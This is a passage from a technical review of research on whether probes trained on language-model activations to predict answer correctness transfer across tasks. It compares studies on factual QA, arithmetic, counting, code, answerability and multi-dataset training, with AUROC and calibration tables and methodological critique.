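Orgad and colleagues looked for the exact answer tokens, the part of a reply that makes it right or wrong. They located these tokens by matching the text against the known answer or, when that failed, by asking a language model to extract the answer. They trained linear probes at several token positions in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The correctness signal was strong just after the question, faded as the reply went on, and peaked at the exact answer.

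The table gives some of the AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct, with each probe trained and tested on the same dataset. The baseline is the lowest logit among the answer tokens. (Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into output probabilities.)

| Dataset | Logit baseline | Probe, end of question | Probe, last token of reply | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
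| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| Math | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| NLI | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and Movies questions are about who played a given character. Math contains short word problems. Winobias and Winogrande test whether the model can identify who or what a pronoun refers to, and NLI tests whether it can identify if one sentence follows from another.

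On Math, a probe on the token at the end of the question had an AUROC of 0.72, while one on the exact answer token had 0.92. This suggests that much of the evidence about correctness became available only once the model had worked through the problem.

#### Transfer between ten datasets

Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on all ten of their datasets. Most of the transferred probes scored above 0.5, but they rarely did better than the logit baseline, which needs no training, on the same dataset. The scores above 0.5 therefore give little support for a general signal.

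The exceptions were between similar tasks. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all test factual recall, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which test common-sense reasoning. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models encode truthfulness in several "skill-specific" ways rather than one universal way. They also found that probes transferred better from TriviaQA to Math than from Math to TriviaQA, and they couldn't explain why.

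The subtraction makes an advantage harder to show on some datasets than on others. On TriviaQA, a probe trained on the dataset itself beats the logits by only 0.10, so a transferred probe has little room to improve on them. On Winogrande, the logits are no better than guessing, so any transfer at all would count as an advantage. Given these differences, the success among the three factual datasets is impressive.

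The subtraction is a good test of whether the probe is worth using, but it is less clear what it shows about a general confidence signal in the model. If the model has an internal measure of confidence, that measure probably affects its output probabilities too. A transferred probe that read the measure correctly might then do only about as well as the logits, and the subtraction would make this look like a failure.

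A probe could learn cues that are specific to one dataset. The sentences in Winobias either follow or go against a stereotype about men's and women's jobs, and language models often get the second kind wrong. A probe could predict many of these errors by detecting that a sentence goes against a stereotype, a method that would work very well on Winobias but be useless for trivia. Poor transfer in such a case would show that the probe had learned a shortcut, but the model might still have a more general signal that the probe did not need.

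### Directions from seven tasks

Azizian and colleagues tried to explain failures like these by comparing the directions that the probes learn. They used three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, and graded the models' own answers with another language model. Their seven datasets were:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions (real questions that people typed into Google) and SimpleQA, which test general knowledge.
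- SQuAD, which asks about a passage of text.
- BioASQ, which has biology questions.
- SVAMP and GSM8K, which have arithmetic word problems.

They trained a logistic-regression probe on each dataset. Their main results use the last layer of Qwen at the token that ends the answer. They found similar patterns at another layer, at the token before that, and in the other two models.

Probes trained on TriviaQA, Natural Questions or SimpleQA transferred to the other two datasets. Biology and mathematics were outside this group, and most other combinations lost a lot of accuracy compared with a probe trained on the target task. Orgad and colleagues also found that factual datasets form a group, although the datasets, models and token probed were mostly different.

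#### Comparing two probes

The cosine similarity of two probes measures the angle between their weight vectors:

$$\cos(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{\theta_1^\top\theta_2}{\lVert\theta_1\rVert\,\lVert\theta_2\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well.

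Across all the pairs, the cosine between directions had a correlation of 0.59 with transfer, measured as the difference in AUROC from a probe trained on the target task. Pairs with more similar directions tended to lose less AUROC, but the cosine accounts for only about 35% of the variation in transfer.

The correlation is also less certain than its reported p-value (0.000038) implies. Seven datasets give 42 combinations of training and test task, and the p-value is what 42 independent points would give. But there are only 21 different cosines, because the angle between TriviaQA and GSM8K, for example, is the same whichever one is the training task. For the same reason, the cosine can't explain why transfer is sometimes better in one direction than in the other.

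Azizian and colleagues go further and call the angle between the probes the cause of the losses, which is hard to establish from a correlation. If different features are useful for two tasks, the probes will point in different directions and transfer badly, and the angle is just another way to describe the difference between the tasks.

#### Is a cosine below 0.5 orthogonal?

The paper's title calls the directions orthogonal, and its text describes cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal. But a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, which people would not normally call nearly perpendicular in two or three dimensions.

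The description fits even less well in high dimensions. Qwen's activations have 3,584 numbers, and the cosine between two random directions in such a space has a standard deviation of 1/√3584, or about 0.017. If activations varied equally in all directions, we would expect unrelated probes to have cosines within a few hundredths of zero. Activations don't vary equally, so chance can probably produce larger cosines than that, but 0.4 would still be a lot of overlap.

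A simplified model shows what such an overlap could be worth. Suppose that activations for right and wrong answers form two round clouds of the same size, and that a probe trained on the target task points straight from one to the other and has an AUROC of *A*. Another probe at cosine *c* to it would then have

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\big(c\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *A* = 0.85, a cosine of 0.7 gives 0.77, a cosine of 0.5 gives 0.70, and a cosine of 0.2 gives 0.58. Only a cosine of zero gives 0.50. So a probe at 60 degrees would lose a lot of its accuracy and still be far from useless.

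Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which can make the plain cosine between two probes misleadingly high or low. Mahalanobis cosine similarity, discussed later in this report, corrects for this. A probe with thousands of weights, trained on a limited number of graded answers, will also have errors in its direction, and these pull cosines towards zero even when the underlying signals are the same. The natural baseline is the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves of one dataset. If that were only 0.8, a cosine of 0.5 between tasks would look fairly high.

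"Partly overlapping" would more fairly describe pairs with cosines just below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues found lower cosines in the other models, where "orthogonal" may fit some pairs better.

#### Sparse probes and separate clusters

As a second comparison, Azizian and colleagues trained sparse probes. These replace the usual penalty on squared weights with a penalty on their absolute size:

$$\lambda\sum_{j}\lvert\theta_j\rvert$$

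The new penalty sets many of the weights to exactly zero, so each probe uses only some of the 3,584 numbers. The sparse probes were about as accurate as the ordinary ones, and most pairs of probes shared less than 15% of the numbers they used. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30%.

The low overlap is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it appears, because sparse probes are known to be unstable. When several numbers carry much the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps. Two probes could therefore use different numbers to detect the same signal. The ordering of the pairs by overlap is more informative than the low overlap itself, and it matches their ordering by cosine.

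Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. Most tasks formed their own clusters, though the three general-knowledge datasets mixed somewhat. Right and wrong answers were much less clearly separated than the tasks.

Separate clusters can explain why a cut-off fails to transfer, but not why the ranking is bad. If the GSM8K activations were just the trivia activations shifted by a constant, a trivia probe would add the same amount to every GSM8K score, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The ranking fails only if the direction from wrong to right answers differs between the clusters, and a t-SNE plot doesn't reliably show this.

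#### Training on the other six tasks

Azizian and colleagues also ran the leave-one-out test, training a probe on six tasks and testing it on the seventh. For every target task, the probe's AUROC was substantially lower than that of a probe trained on that task, so more variety in the training data did not solve the problem.

They then asked whether the right direction could be built out of the other six. They took the six separately trained probes and looked for the best weighted sum of them:

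$$\theta_\alpha=\sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

They chose the six weights using graded answers from the target task, which a transferred probe would not have. Even so, the combined probe did worse than one trained freely on the target task. This is better evidence than the cosines because it measures performance directly, under conditions that favor the other tasks. It shows that a task's own probe uses some signal that the other six lack. It may also use a shared signal, though, since a probe that used both would still beat one that used only the shared signal.

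A more flexible estimator didn't help either. Azizian and colleagues trained a mixture of 16 small neural networks, with a gate that selects which of them to use for each answer. On an unseen task, the mixture did about as well as a linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when they tuned its settings on that task.

In Azizian and colleagues' last comparison, however, a single linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed almost as well as the seven specialised probes. So did a probe made by adding up the weights of the seven. They take the summed probe's success as evidence that the directions are orthogonal, reasoning that overlapping directions would interfere with one another.

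This argument seems backwards, because directions with a positive cosine reinforce one another when added, and only opposing directions cancel. If seven directions of equal length were perpendicular to one another, their sum would have a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with each of them. In the simplified model above, an AUROC of 0.85 would then fall to 0.65. If every pair had a cosine of 0.4, it would fall only to 0.76.

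The small loss that Azizian and colleagues found therefore suggests either that the directions overlap, or that each task's activations vary little along the other tasks' directions. In the second case, the sum works as seven separate probes that rarely interfere with each other. Other researchers have had more success with joint training, as discussed later.

#### Setting a cautious cut-off

Someone who has to use a transferred probe anyway could make it more cautious. Azizian and colleagues tried this with conformal prediction, which uses graded answers to choose a cut-off that should let through no more than a set share of wrong answers. They set the limit at 30%, trained and calibrated on the other tasks, and tested on the one left out. The table gives averages over the test tasks, along with the 80th percentile for wrong answers:

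| Method | Wrong answers accepted | 80th percentile | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cut-off | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal prediction | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal prediction for several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Standard conformal prediction met the limit on average but missed it by a wide margin on some tasks. The version designed for several tasks was much safer, but it rejected about three-quarters of the right answers. It still accepted right answers at more than twice the rate of wrong ones, so the transferred scores contained some information about the new tasks.

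### From plain statements to answers

Bao and colleagues are more optimistic about the same kind of transfer. They trained probes for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on six subjects, using plain statements like "The salmon is a fish" and negated ones, and then tested the probes on question answering.

The MMLU data had 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects, each paired once with its right answer and once with a wrong one. The TriviaQA data had 20 answers to each question, sampled from the model itself. The probes ranked answers better than chance on both, and generally did better when the prompt included worked examples. On MMLU, giving three of the five examples wrong answers made almost no difference. The probes seem to have judged the final answer and used the earlier ones only as context.

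They also compared these probes with ones trained on MMLU. The probes trained on simple statements generally had the higher AUROC, so the transfer gap was negative. The MMLU probes may have been weak, though. Their training set had about 4,000 question-and-answer pairs, close to the number of weights in the probe, and many of the questions were probably too hard for the model. The model knew nearly all of the simple statements, so the difference between true and false would have been much clearer in its activations, and a clear signal from another task may be more useful for training than a noisy one from the target task.

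In this experiment, MMLU also tests something slightly different from confidence estimation. The probe had to tell a right answer from a wrong one that the researchers supplied, whereas a confidence estimator has to detect the model's own mistakes. Those are harder to detect, because a model tends to give wrong answers to which it assigns high probability. The TriviaQA test does use the model's own answers.

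The disagreement with Azizian and colleagues is smaller than it seems. Both groups found that probes transfer to general-knowledge questions, and Bao and colleagues did not test arithmetic word problems, where transfer was worst. Bao and colleagues also counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, while Azizian and colleagues compared each probe with one trained on the target task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 could therefore count as a success in one paper and a failure in the other.

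The groups also read different layers. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of the 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because true and false statements were furthest apart there relative to their spread. Azizian and colleagues used layers 24 and 32 of the instruction-tuned version. Later layers are closer to the choice of the next token, so they may contain more task-specific information, though neither paper tests this explanation.

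The claim that better models have more transferable signals rests mainly on the experiments with negation and other logical changes, which covered models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The question-answering results come from two models of similar size, so they can't show much of a trend.

Bao and colleagues also tested a probe trained on statements as a filter for Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. Keeping only the answers that the probe scored above 0.5 raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1% and retained about 80% of the answers, which means the probe rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. That is useful for a probe that had never seen a graded answer to a trivia question, though it still let through nearly two-thirds of the mistakes.

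## Which changes of task break an estimator: subject, format, skill, difficulty and instructions

When a probe moves from trivia to arithmetic word problems, the subject changes, but the questions also need a different skill, take more steps and have longer worked answers. The groups of tasks that Azizian and colleagues found therefore don't show which of these changes does the damage. It helps to separate six kinds of change:

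| What changes | Training example | Test example |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Which country is Hungerford in? | Which element has atomic number 34? |
| Answer format | What is the capital of Australia? | The same question with four cities to choose from |
| Skill | Who wrote *Middlemarch*? | If Anna owns a spaniel, does she own a dog? |
| Difficulty | What is 37 + 15? | What is (37 + 15) / (12 − 8)? |
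| Prompt wording | Is Paris in France? | Judge whether this is correct: Paris is in France. |
| Reading position | What is 17 × 6? (read at the question mark) | What is 17 × 6? (read at the answer, 102) |

Few experiments change only one of these. The ones that come closest use statements or prompts that researchers built for the purpose.

### Harder statements about the same cities

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi varied the number of steps needed to tell whether a statement is true. Six of their tasks use the same knowledge, which is what country a city is in, and three use arithmetic. The examples below follow their templates:

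| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Single fact | The city of Paris is in France. |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in France: Paris, Lyon. |
| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Germany: Rome, Munich, Oslo, Dortmund, Lima. |
| Counting, six cities | The same, with separate counts for two countries |
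| Arithmetic, one to three operations | 37 + 15 = 52 |

The probes read the last token of each statement. At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a probe trained on single facts worked well on negated facts and pairs of facts, but poorly on the two longer counting tasks. It also worked fairly well on two-city lists, probably because the model can check two facts without counting.

A probe trained on the two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, which is close to chance, while a probe trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The transfer gap was 0.25 even though the two tasks share a sentence template and draw on the same facts.

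Longer lists also make longer statements, which could be the real cause. Poulis and colleagues tested lists of intermediate length and found that AUROC fell from about 1 to about 0.8 with three cities, then barely changed with four or five. This fits a problem with counting better than one with length, although they ran this check only on probes trained and tested on the same task.

Arithmetic showed a similar decline. A probe trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. A probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. This may not be a failure of transfer, because even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. A linear probe could therefore detect little at the probed token. The model wrote out no working, so it may not have computed the answer. The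 training sets were also small, with 700 statements for each arithmetic task.

This objection is weaker for the five-city lists, because the activations held enough information for an AUROC of 0.82 and the probe from the easier task still missed most of that information. All four models tested, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, showed the same drop on harder statements.

### Which layer the probe reads

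A probe can be nearly perfect on its own task at many layers but transfer at only some of them. The single-fact probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on negated facts was close to 0. They ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one, as a probe that ignored the "not" would. By the middle layers, the single-fact probes handled negation well.

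Poulis and colleagues compared two directions at each layer. One separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation, and the other reverses for negated statements. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the stable one about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, and by layer 16 the stable direction explained more than the reversing one.

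Bao and colleagues also used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and a slightly later layer might have given them better transfer to negated statements.

Truth became readable at a later layer for arithmetic and genuine counting than for simple facts, so a layer chosen on facts can be too early for arithmetic. This doesn't seem to be a general rule for confidence estimators, because Cencerrado and colleagues found that trivia needed a much later layer than arithmetic in Llama 3.3 70B.

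### Asking the model for a judgement

The experiments above mostly used bare statements. Poulis and colleagues also put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For the three simplest fact tasks, the directions of probes trained with this prompt were almost perpendicular to those of probes trained without it. Other prompts that asked for a judgement gave directions close to the one from the first prompt.

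Probes trained on bare statements often did worse on prompted ones. The drop was sharp at some layers for single and negated facts, consistently large for counting, and smaller for arithmetic.

The prompt also improved transfer between some tasks. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred only weakly to the three simplest fact tasks when the model saw bare statements, but its AUROC on those tasks averaged 0.96 when the prompt asked for a judgement. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor. In the two Gemma models, the prompt mainly helped probes trained on counting, so the benefit depends on the model.

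It is less clear that the request for a judgement turned the direction. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", the direction stayed close to the one for bare statements. When they kept "Answer:" and replaced the question with nonsense ("Green table running bright"), the direction still moved a long way, though not as far. Much of the rotation may therefore come from the cue that an answer is due. The better transfer did need the request, since the nonsense prompt didn't improve transfer.

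One possible explanation is that a model about to reply "yes" or "no" has to represent its judgments about sums and facts in the same form. The probe might then be detecting the upcoming reply, which would make it close to P(True). In any case, a probe trained under one kind of prompt needs retesting before it is used under another.

### Typing errors against a new task

In *Unsure but Certain*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2027) tested a fixed probe on prompts with typing errors and on a different task. Their main model, LLaDA 8B, is a diffusion language model, which fills in an answer over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. The probe's input is the average activation over the answer's tokens.

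They trained it once on GSM8K, using clean prompts and prompts with swapped letters, and then applied it without any retraining. The table compares its AUROC with that of the confidence computed from the model's output probabilities:

| Test prompts | Output confidence | Fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, swapped letters as in training | 0.575 | 0.720 |
| GSM8K, wrong keys | 0.613 | 0.740 |
| GSM8K, extra letters | 0.652 | 0.759 |
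| GSM8K, missing words | 0.589 | 0.624 |
| GSM8K, swapped letters at a third of the severity | 0.627 | 0.766 |
| GSM8K, swapped letters at twice the severity | 0.671 | 0.740 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.483 | 0.503 |

The GSM8K probe kept most of its advantage under new kinds and amounts of noise, except when words were missing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, its gain of 0.021 was too small to distinguish from zero. A probe retrained on ARC-Challenge gained 0.105, so the activations contained a useful signal that the GSM8K probe missed.

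Yadav and colleagues conclude that the direction is specific to the task. That is reasonable for GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, but these differ in subject, answer format and skill, and ARC-Challenge was the only new task they tried with the fixed probe. They also found that probes trained on the target task itself helped on only five of eleven benchmarks, so a failed transfer to any of the other six would be little evidence that the direction is task-specific.

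### Intermediate answers in mathematics and logic

Reasoning models write long working before they reply, and often reach an answer and then try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct. They split the working wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" marked a new attempt, and had another language model grade the answer in each piece. The probe's input was the model's last-layer activations at the end of the piece. The probe was linear or a small neural network, depending on the dataset.

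The table gives AUROC, with ECE in brackets, for R1-Distill-Llama-8B. KnowLogic contains multiple-choice logic problems.

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |
| The target dataset | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.80 (0.10) | 0.67 (0.07) |

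Probes transferred between GSM8K and MATH with almost no loss in performance. Zhang and colleagues describe transfer between logic and mathematics as unstable, but the losses are smaller than the raw scores suggest. The MATH probe scored 0.63 on KnowLogic, compared with only 0.67 for a probe trained on KnowLogic itself.

The subject seems even less decisive in other models. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a probe trained on logic had an AUROC of 0.83 on GSM8K and 0.89 on MATH. In QwQ-32B, a probe trained on MATH had an AUROC of only 0.55 on GSM8K, though both datasets contain math problems.

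These probes did much better on GSM8K than the question-only estimators trained on trivia. They had the advantage of reading the activations after the model had done some working, and their training data also required reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tried predicting from earlier points in the working whether the coming answer would be correct. A tenth of the way through, accuracy was 14 points below its peak of 79%, and halfway through it was still 10 points below. Most of the remaining improvement came just before the answer.

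#### Accuracy changes and calibration

Calibration degraded most on AIME's competition problems, where all three transferred probes had an ECE of at least 0.25. The accuracy, precision and recall of the probe trained on AIME imply that only about 12% of the intermediate answers in the AIME test were right, compared with 71% in the GSM8K training data and 77% in the MATH training data. Probes trained on mostly correct answers were probably far too confident on AIME. The AUROCs on AIME are also uncertain because the test had only 30 problems.

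Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, found an error in the opposite direction. They trained linear probes to predict whether a language-model judge had correctly picked the better of two responses. The probes were trained on one collection of comparisons and tested on two others. Across six judges, the probes' ECE was 0.05 to 0.14 on JudgeBench, which is hard, and 0.07 to 0.19 on RewardBench, which is easier and where the probes were underconfident. The judges' own stated confidence is usually too high, but its ECE on RewardBench was only 0.01 to 0.08 because the judges were usually right there.

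Transferred probes' scores don't change enough when the model's accuracy changes, so they are too low on an easy task and too high on a hard one. Radharapu and colleagues argue that caution is desirable where mistakes are costly, but the AIME result suggests that transferred probes aren't cautious in general.

A probe could also be well calibrated on JudgeBench and still rank verdicts poorly. Across seven judges, the probes' AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.71. The probe for the judge based on Llama 8B had an ECE of 0.12 but ranked verdicts barely better than chance.

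### Questions that have no answer

Researchers have also trained probes to detect whether a question can be answered at all. The label depends on the question and its context, not on the model's reply, so the target differs from correctness, but the problem of transfer is similar.

In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) gave three models questions with passages that did or didn't contain the answer. They trained linear probes on the last layer at the first token of the reply, using 800 examples from each of three datasets. In-distribution F1 scores, which combine the share of unanswerable questions the probe catches with the share of flagged questions that are in fact unanswerable, ranged from 75 to 91.

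The scores fell on the other datasets but stayed well above those of probes trained on the first layer, which holds almost no information about context. Slobodkin and colleagues took this as evidence of an abstract answerability signal. However, the first-layer probes are a fairly weak baseline. Their F1 scores were 15 to 48, while calling every question unanswerable would score about 67, 82 and 57 on the three test sets.

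#### Sparse-autoencoder features

If ordinary probes pick up quirks of their training data, features learned without labels might transfer better. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time, drawn from a very large set. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on Gemma 2 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, using sets of about 131,000 features. They searched for the single features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions about SQuAD's passages, and compared them with linear probes trained on the same data.

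The probes had an in-distribution accuracy of about 0.9, against 0.8 for the best features, but neither approach was reliably better on new datasets. At layer 31, both did well on equations with a missing variable. A few features matched the probe on another set of passage questions, and some beat it on questions about celebrities, but the features did badly on yes-or-no questions.

The celebrity questions change what "answerable" means. The model has to find the answer in a passage for SQuAD, but for the celebrity set it has to recognise whether a name belongs to a famous actor or is a random combination of first name and surname. A probe trained only on passages would not necessarily learn to make that distinction.

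When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each. Useful features therefore existed for the other datasets, but searching on SQuAD didn't find them. Combining several SQuAD features improved the in-distribution results but didn't beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

They also trained ten linear probes on different samples of SQuAD. The probes pointed in very similar directions, but their accuracy on other datasets varied a lot. Small differences in direction that hardly matter on the training dataset can apparently affect accuracy on others, which is another reason not to judge transfer from the angle between probes.

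Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either method. This is compatible with the large effect of asking for a judgement, because all five versions still asked the model to answer the question from the passage.

### Contest problems and library code

Code is a good test case because running a program against tests shows whether it works. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, a master's thesis, trained estimators on LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic problems, and BigCodeBench, which requires correct use of software libraries. The estimators were sets of decision trees that read the activations at one or two tokens of the response. The table gives AUROC when BigCodeBench used short instructions:

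| Model | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | Trained on BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench | Trained on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | 0.648 | 0.684 | 0.824 | 0.903 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.597 | 0.653 | 0.734 | 0.861 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.584 | 0.641 | 0.777 | 0.891 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.615 | 0.731 | 0.741 | 0.854 |

Each figure is the best result from several choices of token, so all of them are slightly high. Transfer is fairly similar in the two directions when measured against an estimator trained on the target task. Counting only the part of AUROC above 0.5, the transferred estimators kept 65% to 80% of what a target-trained estimator achieved on LiveCodeBench, and 50% to 81% on BigCodeBench. AUROC itself is much higher for transfer to LiveCodeBench, but LiveCodeBench is also much easier to predict.

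Klassert also trained on a version of BigCodeBench with the same problems but prompts structured like those of LiveCodeBench. This raised AUROC on LiveCodeBench from 0.777 to 0.843 for Nemotron and from 0.741 to 0.815 for Olmo, and hardly changed it for the other two models. So for two of the four models, prompt structure seems to account for more than half of the transfer gap. The new prompts probably also changed the programs the models wrote, so the two versions differ in more than wording.

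Changing only the type of library did little harm. Klassert trained estimators on six of the seven areas of BigCodeBench, such as cryptography and networking, and tested them on the seventh, leaving out each area in turn. For each of the four models, the average change in AUROC from the in-distribution result was between −0.020 and +0.022. Training on six areas makes this an easier test than training on one area and testing on another.

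The estimators also worked at different reading positions, though less well at some. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, AUROC was 0.905 when training and testing used tokens very near the end of the response, and 0.820 when they used random tokens from anywhere between the start of the code and the end.

### Which changes do the most damage

Changing the subject seems to harm an estimator least when the skill and question format stay the same. The results for library areas support this, as do those for the earlier classifiers transferred between statements about cities, animals and companies. Both used varied training data, however, so they are weaker evidence about an estimator trained on one narrow subject.

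Difficulty is the controlled change with the best evidence of serious damage. Going from two cities to five removed most of the probe's ability to rank statements, even though the subject and template stayed the same. But probes on intermediate answers transferred well between GSM8K and MATH in most models, and those datasets also differ in difficulty. Difficulty may matter less once the model has written out its working. The experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure, since the city probe predicts whether supplied statements are true, while the GSM8K and MATH probes judge a model's own answers.

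A change in the model's accuracy between tasks may affect calibration more than any change in the questions themselves. A change in difficulty usually involves both, so an experiment would have to match accuracy across tasks to separate the two effects.

Skill and answer format are even harder to separate. GSM8K and ARC-Challenge differ in both, and transfer between them almost completely failed. The mathematics datasets and KnowLogic also differ in both, but the losses there were often modest. A difference in skill or format is therefore not enough on its own to make an estimator fail. None of these studies ran the simple experiment that would isolate format, which is to ask the same questions with and without answer options and test each estimator on the version it wasn't trained on.

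## Changing what the estimator is trained on

A probe trained on one dataset can learn any feature that correlates with correct answers there, including features that don't predict correctness on other datasets. Researchers have tried to prevent this by training the probe on many datasets at once, training it to predict something other than correctness, and restricting it to activations the model uses to work out its answer.

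### Training on 41 datasets

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a linear probe only on TruthfulQA in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the probe was 82% accurate on new TruthfulQA questions but averaged only 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%. A difference-of-means probe fell from 77% to 51%. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% on those eight datasets.

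These results are accuracies, not AUROCs. The probes classify an answer as correct if its score is above zero. That threshold may be wrong for a new dataset, so a probe with near-chance accuracy could still tend to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

Liu and colleagues then collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 kinds of task, such as reading comprehension, fact checking and spotting paraphrases. They trained the probe on the 41 datasets from 14 of these kinds and held out the other three: short factual questions, news summaries and sentence completion. The probe judged answers supplied with the data, not ones the model wrote. When a dataset had no wrong answers, they usually had GPT-4 write plausible ones.

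The probe's input was the output of attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. Liu and colleagues trained a preliminary probe on each head, kept the few heads whose probes worked best on each training dataset, and fitted a single linear probe to their combined outputs. The table gives the accuracy of logistic-regression probes on the held-out tasks and, in the last column, the accuracy of asking the model directly, usually with a few examples from a different task.

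| Test dataset | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on 41 datasets | Trained on all 49 | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 60% | 64% | 67% | 57% |
| TriviaQA | 55% | 71% | 75% | 70% |
| SciQ (science questions) | 51% | 77% | 83% | 82% |
| XSum (summaries) | 58% | 64% | 90% | 67% |
| CNN/Daily Mail (summaries) | 52% | 81% | 96% | 66% |
| Story Cloze (story endings) | 62% | 71% | 73% | 66% |
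| HellaSwag (next events) | 50% | 64% | 74% | 56% |
| CoPA (causes and effects) | 47% | 62% | 75% | 55% |
| Average | 54% | 69% | 79% | 65% |

Training on more datasets raised average accuracy by 15 points. The factual questions were not entirely new to the probe, because its training data included versions of Natural Questions and TriviaQA with answers rewritten as long sentences. The gains on summaries and sentence completion are better evidence of transfer to a new kind of task.

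The probe may also have learned to recognise GPT-4's writing, since GPT-4 wrote the wrong summaries and the right ones came from the original datasets. Adding the CNN/Daily Mail summaries to the training data raised accuracy on XSum only from 64% to 66%, but adding XSum's own examples raised it to 90%. A jump that large suggests the probe used some cue specific to how the XSum pairs were made. Recognising GPT-4 can't explain all of the transfer, though, because accuracy also rose on SciQ and Story Cloze, whose wrong answers come from the datasets themselves.

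#### Why variety could help

Accuracy generally rose as Liu and colleagues increased the number of training tasks from one to 14. The number of examples per dataset mattered much less, and ten worked about as well as 800.

A simplified model shows why this might happen. Suppose that the difference of means on each dataset is the sum of a part *s*, shared by all the datasets, and a part specific to that dataset. The specific parts all have the same length, *r* times that of *s*, and are perpendicular to *s* and to one another. Averaging over *m* datasets leaves *s* unchanged but shrinks the specific part by a factor of √*m*, so the cosine between the averaged direction and the shared one is

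$$\cos=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2/m}}$$

If the specific part is twice as long as the shared one, the cosine is 0.45 with one dataset and 0.95 with 41. More examples from the same dataset would not raise the cosine, because they would only give a better estimate of the same mixture.

The model assumes that a shared part exists, so it can't be used to prove that one does. A larger collection is also more likely to contain something similar to the test task, which would raise accuracy even if no signal were common to every task.

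Difference-of-means probes trained on the 41 datasets did slightly better than logistic regression, at 70%, and reached 77% for Mistral 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B Chat. But asking the 13B model directly gave 73%, so the probe was only one point better.

Fine-tuning the whole 7B model on the same data did better than any of its probes, at 78%. Liu and colleagues then applied their logistic-regression probe, trained on the original model, to the fine-tuned model's activations without retraining it, and the probe's accuracy rose from 69% to 75%. This suggests that fine-tuning mostly strengthened a feature the model already had, because a newly created feature would probably not line up with the old probe.

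### Five question-answering datasets

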